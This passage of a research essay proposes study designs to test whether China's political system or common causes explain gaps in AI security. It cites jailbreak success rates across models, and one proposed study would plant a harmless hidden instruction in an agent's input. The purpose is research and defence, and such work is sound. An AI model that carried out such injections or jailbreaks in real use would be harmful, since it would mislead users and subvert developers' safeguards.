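Ronald Fisher used the same 70 arrangements in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) to test a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She had to pick out the four milk-first cups from eight. Fisher put the cups in random order, so if she got them all right, he could reasonably conclude that she could taste the difference. But nobody assigned AI developers to countries at random, so although the p-value of 0.03 makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, it doesn't show which national difference is responsible. If the four Chinese models were also the four open-weight ones, relabelling the groups "open" and "closed" would give the same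 p-value.

Testing more models from the same two countries would not settle the cause. If researchers tested 20 models from each country and every model from one scored below every model from the other, the p-value would be about one in 69 billion, but the cause would be just as uncertain. Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang explain why in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data* (2007). When a supposed cause varies only between groups, the number of groups limits what researchers can learn, however many members each group has. Here the groups are two countries. One of them must score lower even if the political system has no effect, so the p-value at the level of countries is 1.

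Models from the same developer also aren't independent. If the eight models came from two developers in each country, there would be only six ways to assign the countries to the four developers, so even a perfect split between the countries would have a p-value of 2/6, or 0.33.

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) compares four American and three Chinese models, but treats the individual model as its main unit of analysis and nationality only as a "secondary descriptive lens". This is sensible, because with seven models, even a perfect split by nationality would give a p-value of 2/35, just under 0.06.

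### Matched pairs

Comparing each Chinese model with a similar American model can reduce confounding. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin's *The Central Role of the Propensity Score* (1983) showed how to match on many traits at once by combining them into one number, the probability that a case with those traits belongs to the treated group. That method needs many cases and groups whose traits overlap. There are only about ten leading developers, so choosing pairs by hand, matched on capability and openness, is more realistic.

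If the political-system view is right, much of the gap should remain within matched pairs of developers. If the common-causes view is right, the gap should shrink towards zero as the developers in each pair become more alike. Matching can't control for chip access, however, because no leading American developer is under an export ban.

Pal's results include one good pair for comparing countries, though that wasn't the study's purpose. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B are open-weight models of almost the same size, and Pal accessed both through the same service. Jailbreaks succeeded on 12.6 percent of 400 prompts against the Chinese model and 17.4 percent against the American one. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't show a Chinese disadvantage. One pair of ageing models is weak evidence about the newest ones. However, such data are cheap to collect, since Pal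 is an independent researcher who relied largely on free and low-cost services.

A matched study would also need people to check the scoring. Pal found that the AI model judging the answers agreed less with a human reviewer as more attacks succeeded (r = −0.96), so the scores were least reliable for the models most vulnerable to attack.

A placebo comparison could show whether the matching worked. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used this method to study censorship. It compared DeepSeek's moral judgements with those of Western models on Mandarin prompts about institutions, then repeated the comparison with neutral Mandarin prompts and with English prompts about institutions. Censorship specific to Chinese-language political content should appear only in the first comparison, and DeepSeek did differ most there. A security study could include a task that party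 rule shouldn't affect, such as finding arithmetic errors in a spreadsheet. If the Chinese models did worse on that task too, the pairs would still differ in something other than politics.

### Third countries

China and the United States differ in wealth, chip access and form of government, but other countries combine these factors differently. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of monarchies whose citizens can't vote their rulers out, but its developers are well funded and can buy advanced American chips with Washington's permission. France and South Korea are democracies whose developers trail the American leaders and publish many open-weight models. If form of government matters most, Emirati models should resemble Chinese ones in security, and French and Korean models should resemble American ones. If money, openness and experience matter most, Emirati models should be closer to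 American ones, and French and Korean models closer to Chinese ones.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models with jailbreaks written for ten countries. More than 90 percent succeeded against Mistral-Large-3, from France, and against Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, compared with 2.8 percent against Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet. The two weak models are open-weight and come from different democracies. This fits the common-causes view but doesn't rule out an additional effect of party rule in China.

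Testers should choose models that a country's own developers trained from scratch. K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in 2025, began as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so a weakness in it could come from the Chinese developer, the Emirati one or both. Adaptation can also create weaknesses. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) used 75 jailbreak templates to produce 750 answers from each model. It found that Thai and Nordic adaptations of Meta's Llama3-8B were easier to jailbreak than the original, which looks like an effect of retraining rather than of Thai or Nordic politics.

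Falcon, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, and EXAONE, from the South Korean company LG, are better candidates. Both are open-weight, so anyone can run the same attacks on them as on Qwen and Llama. But the UAE has no ruling party and doesn't have China's intelligence or vulnerability laws. A secure Emirati model would therefore count against the claim that autocracy in general weakens security, but it wouldn't show that Communist Party control is harmless.

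Too few countries build advanced models for a statistical test. Even if security practices divided perfectly by political system, the test would need about three autocracies and five democracies to give a p-value below 0.05 (2/56, or 0.04).

### Manus and other firms that move

A firm that moves to another country keeps many of its people and habits but comes under a different government. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used a similar idea to study United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore parking fines. Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid, apparently because they had brought their habits with them. But unpaid violations fell by almost 98 percent when the city gained the power to confiscate diplomats' licence plates in 2002, so enforcement evidently mattered far more than habit.

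The political-system view predicts that an AI developer's security practice will improve after it leaves China, compared with similar developers that stay. The common-causes view predicts little change unless the move also brings money, experienced staff or more demanding customers.

The AI-agent company Manus seems a less than ideal case because the Chinese government still had power over it after it left China. Its founders started it there and moved the headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported that the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale in April 2026. Beijing also reportedly restricted foreign travel by two of the founders. Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported that by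 September the founders were running Manus as an independent company again.

Manus moved its offices without fully leaving China's political system. Malay Mail (2025) cites a Singaporean newspaper's report that the parent company was still based in China after the team began hiring in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover* reports that the founders considered a Chinese joint venture and a Hong Kong listing. In October the company announced it had raised over $500 million from investors including Tencent. It had already said it was forming teams to develop products for the Chinese market, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

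The little evidence on Manus's security practice comes from after the move. Staufer and colleagues, who collected information up to the end of 2025, found public information on Manus in only one of eight safety fields. Moonshot, which had stayed in China, had the same score, and no other developer in their index did worse. The common-causes view predicts this result, but so does the political-system view if Manus was still within Beijing's reach after moving. There is no score from before the move to show whether moving changed anything.

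The months under Meta do not separate the explanations any better, because Manus's new owner was both rich and American. Leaving Meta also affected users' data. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus said it would delete what some users had generated since 29 December 2025, partly to comply with rules "in specific jurisdictions", which it did not name in that passage.

Malay Mail names two other Chinese AI companies, HeyGen and Genspark, that moved to the United States to avoid regulatory constraints. Firms that move to avoid regulation may already differ from those that stay, and neither of these companies trains frontier models. A foreign stock-market listing is a weaker test because the firm stays in China. The listings to date, by Zhipu and MiniMax, are weaker still because they were in Hong Kong, which is under Beijing's authority.

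### The same firm before and after a new rule

When a new law takes effect, researchers can compare a developer's practice before and after it. They also need developers that the law doesn't cover, since practice may be changing everywhere. The usual method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change among uncovered developers from the change among covered ones. Suppose the share of models with published risk tests rises from 50 to 80 percent among covered developers and from 10 to 25 percent among the others. The estimated effect of the law is (80 − 50) − (25 − 10) = 15 percentage points. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

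These calculations can easily mislead. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned made-up laws to American states and looked for effects on women's wages. Common methods found a statistically significant effect for up to 45 percent of the laws. One reason is that a state's wages in one year resemble its wages in the next, so ten years of data contain much less information than ten independent observations. Data on successive models from one AI developer have the same problem.

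A before-and-after study measures only the effect of a law, so to learn about political systems, researchers would compare how developers in different countries respond to similar laws. If China made its guidance on loss of control binding, for example, the common-causes view predicts that Chinese developers would respond much as American ones do to a comparable law. The political-system view predicts that they would change their paperwork more than their practice, because nobody independent could check what they did.

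This design needs measurements from before the law takes effect. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly sends the same material to OpenAI's and DeepSeek's services and records the date of each result. It tracks content moderation, but a similar system could track jailbreaks and hijacking. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so researchers have little time left to collect a baseline. Open-weight models are easier to study afterwards, because anyone who has kept an old version can still test it. Developers can withdraw closed models, as Google had done with all its Gemini 1.5 models by September 2025.

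### One company under several governments

Some companies operate under more than one government, so a researcher can compare how the same company behaves under different laws. Apple is a clear case outside frontier AI. Since 2018 it has stored the iCloud data of its customers in mainland China with a company owned by a provincial government, and it keeps the encryption keys in China too. It has no such arrangement for its American customers. Chinese law therefore changed how a rich and experienced American company handles users' data, which the common-causes view doesn't explain.

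A researcher could compare how a Chinese developer that serves customers both at home and abroad, such as Alibaba, treats users in China, Singapore and Germany. The study would cover what the company promises and what it does, including how long it keeps conversations and whether it tells users about a leak. If Chinese law weakens protection, users in China should be less protected than those abroad. Equal treatment would be harder to interpret, because Alibaba answers to the Chinese Communist Party wherever its customers live. The same comparison isn't possible for leading American models, because no American frontier model has the approval it needs to operate lawfully in China, as Help Net Security notes.

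A simpler version is to send the same prompts to one model from different places. Pal did this through connections in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin and found no effect on jailbreaks. The test would have missed a shift of less than about five to eight points in a single city. Requests to most of the models also went through an intermediary, which may have hidden the city they came from, and none of the cities was in China.

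Location may matter more for political content. Pal describes an earlier study by Lipphardt and colleagues of about 700,000 answers from 15 models, in which moderation of sensitive topics differed by up to 60 percent between 12 locations. That study varied language along with location, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

### Timing the repair of reported flaws

Researchers could also report the same kind of flaw to every developer and measure how long each takes to fix it. The researchers would know about every case from the start, so secrecy couldn't distort the count as it does with counts of escaped agents.

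Economists have used this approach to compare governments. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Alberto Chong and colleagues posted letters to non-existent businesses in 159 countries and recorded whether and how quickly the letters came back. Computer scientists have used it to study responses to security flaws. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues warned a randomly chosen half of the operators whose systems were still exposed. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that 39.5 percent of the warned group repaired their systems, compared with 26.8 percent of the others.

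For AI developers the study could work like this:

1. Collect harmless flaws that affect every developer's product, such as a hidden instruction that makes an agent add a meaningless word to its answer.
2. Test only through the researchers' own accounts and within each developer's rules.
3. Send each developer the same report in English and Chinese.
4. For half the flaws, chosen at random, say that the researchers will publish the details after 90 days.
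5. Retest every day, recording when the developer replies, when the flaw stops working and whether users hear about it.

Randomly assigning the deadlines matters most, because each developer can then be compared with itself, which removes the two-country problem from that part of the study. If Chinese developers leave flaws unfixed because nobody at home exposes them, the threat of publication should speed them up more than it does American developers. If they are slow because they lack staff, a deadline should speed them up no more than it does an American company of similar size.

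The researchers must report only harmless flaws, because a Chinese company may have to pass any report to a government ministry within two days. They should also work outside China, where the Chinese rule against publishing unfixed flaws puts them at less risk.

Many developers aren't ready to receive such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that only 64 percent had a channel for reporting flaws, while 18 percent explicitly mentioned flaws specific to AI. Some policies exclude the problems the proposed study would report. Model developers did better than companies that build applications on other firms' models. Staufer and colleagues found a reward scheme or disclosure programme for 18 of 30 agents. The lack of a channel is itself evidence about a developer's security practice, but the researchers would have to decide in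 advance how to score it.

### Blinded tests by evaluators from several countries

All of these designs need measurements that both sides trust, and an evaluator's choice of questions can change which country looks safer. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models for education by researchers at Chinese universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored Chinese models higher on safety than American ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.7 and GLM-5.1 89.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.5 and GPT-5.4 76.6. The American models refused 39.5 to 50.4 percent of the requests that the researchers thought a model should refuse, while three of the four general-purpose Chinese models refused at least 94.7 percent. CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 answered dangerous biology questions more readily than American models did.

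Part of the Chinese lead comes from questions about norms specific to China. Jiang and colleagues separated these from questions about universally recognised harms and found that the lead was 28.9 points larger on the Chinese norms (95 percent interval 18.8 to 38.5). A smaller lead remained on the universal harms. This matters to anyone who treats American tests as neutral, although questions suited to a classroom may be a poor measure of whether a model would help with weapons.

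In a fairer test, institutes from China, the United States and several other countries would each write the same number of questions. Every institute would then mark every question as harmful or harmless without seeing any model's answers. Only questions that every institute marked as harmful would count towards the main result. Graders would see the answers without the models' names, although refusals on topics such as Taiwan could still identify some models.

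A joint test would establish whether there is a gap to explain, but it wouldn't reveal the cause by itself. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run joint tests since 2024, but China wasn't among its founding members.

### How much a result should change a reader's mind

The designs differ in how strongly their results would bear on the dispute. Bayes' rule gives a way to measure this:

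new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the political-system view is right ÷ probability of the result if the common-causes view is right)

Suppose a study finds that Chinese models resist jailbreaks less well than American ones. Both views predict this result, so a reader might give it a probability of 0.9 under the political-system view and 0.7 under the common-causes view. The probabilities in this example are invented. The result multiplies the odds in favour of the political-system view by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so a reader who began at 50 percent confidence in that view should move to about 56 percent. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes evidence this weak as "not worth more than a bare mention".

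Suppose that in the repair study a threat of publication speeds up repairs by Chinese developers much more than repairs by American developers of similar size. That result might have a probability of 0.6 under the political-system view and 0.1 under the common-causes view. It would multiply the odds in favour of the political-system view by 6 and move the same reader from 50 to 86 percent. A sceptic who began at 20 percent should move to 60 percent.

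About seven weak results would together be as strong as one result of this kind, since 1.3 to the seventh power is roughly 6. But this holds only if the results are independent, and seven teams that jailbreak the same DeepSeek model have mostly found the same fact.

An ordinary comparison of jailbreak rates could weaken the political-system view more than it could strengthen it. If Chinese models resisted jailbreaks as well as American ones, the probability of that result would be 0.1 under the political-system view and 0.3 otherwise, so the view's odds would fall to a third of their previous value.

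To use the rule, researchers need to define the two views more sharply, because both allow politics some effect. They could, for example, count the political-system view as right if party rule accounts for at least a quarter of the gap in the outcome they are studying.

### Results that would count against each view

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Brian Nosek and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers should publish their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data, so that nobody can present a lucky finding as a test of a theory. This is particularly important here because supporters of either view can explain almost any result afterwards. Those who favour the political-system view can call a secure Chinese model an exception, while those who favour the common-causes view can usually attribute a remaining difference to another confounder.

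The table lists suggested results that the two sides could agree on before anyone collects data. Fixing the thresholds by then matters more than their exact values.

| Study | Against the political-system view | Against the common-causes view |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Less than a tenth of the gap remains | More than half of the gap remains |
| Third countries | Emirati models do as well as American ones of equal capability; French and Korean open models do as badly as Chinese ones | Emirati models do as badly as Chinese ones; French and Korean models do clearly better than both |
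| Firms that move | No improvement in two years compared with similar firms that stayed in China | Clear improvement with no increase in money or staff |
| Similar new laws | Chinese developers' practice changes as much as American developers' | It changes less than half as much |
| One company, several governments | Users in China get the same protection as users elsewhere | Users in China get less protection although the company and product are the same |
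| Repair of reported flaws | Chinese developers are as fast as American ones of similar size, and deadlines help both equally | Chinese developers take at least twice as long, and deadlines remove most of the difference |
| Blinded joint tests | No gap on harms that every country recognises | A gap that remains between models matched on capability and openness |

A result would be evidence against only the mechanism and outcome that the study measured. If Chinese developers repaired flaws as fast as American developers, the argument about exposure by outsiders would be much weaker for product flaws. The argument about official access to users' data would be unaffected, because outside researchers cannot observe secret requests from intelligence services.
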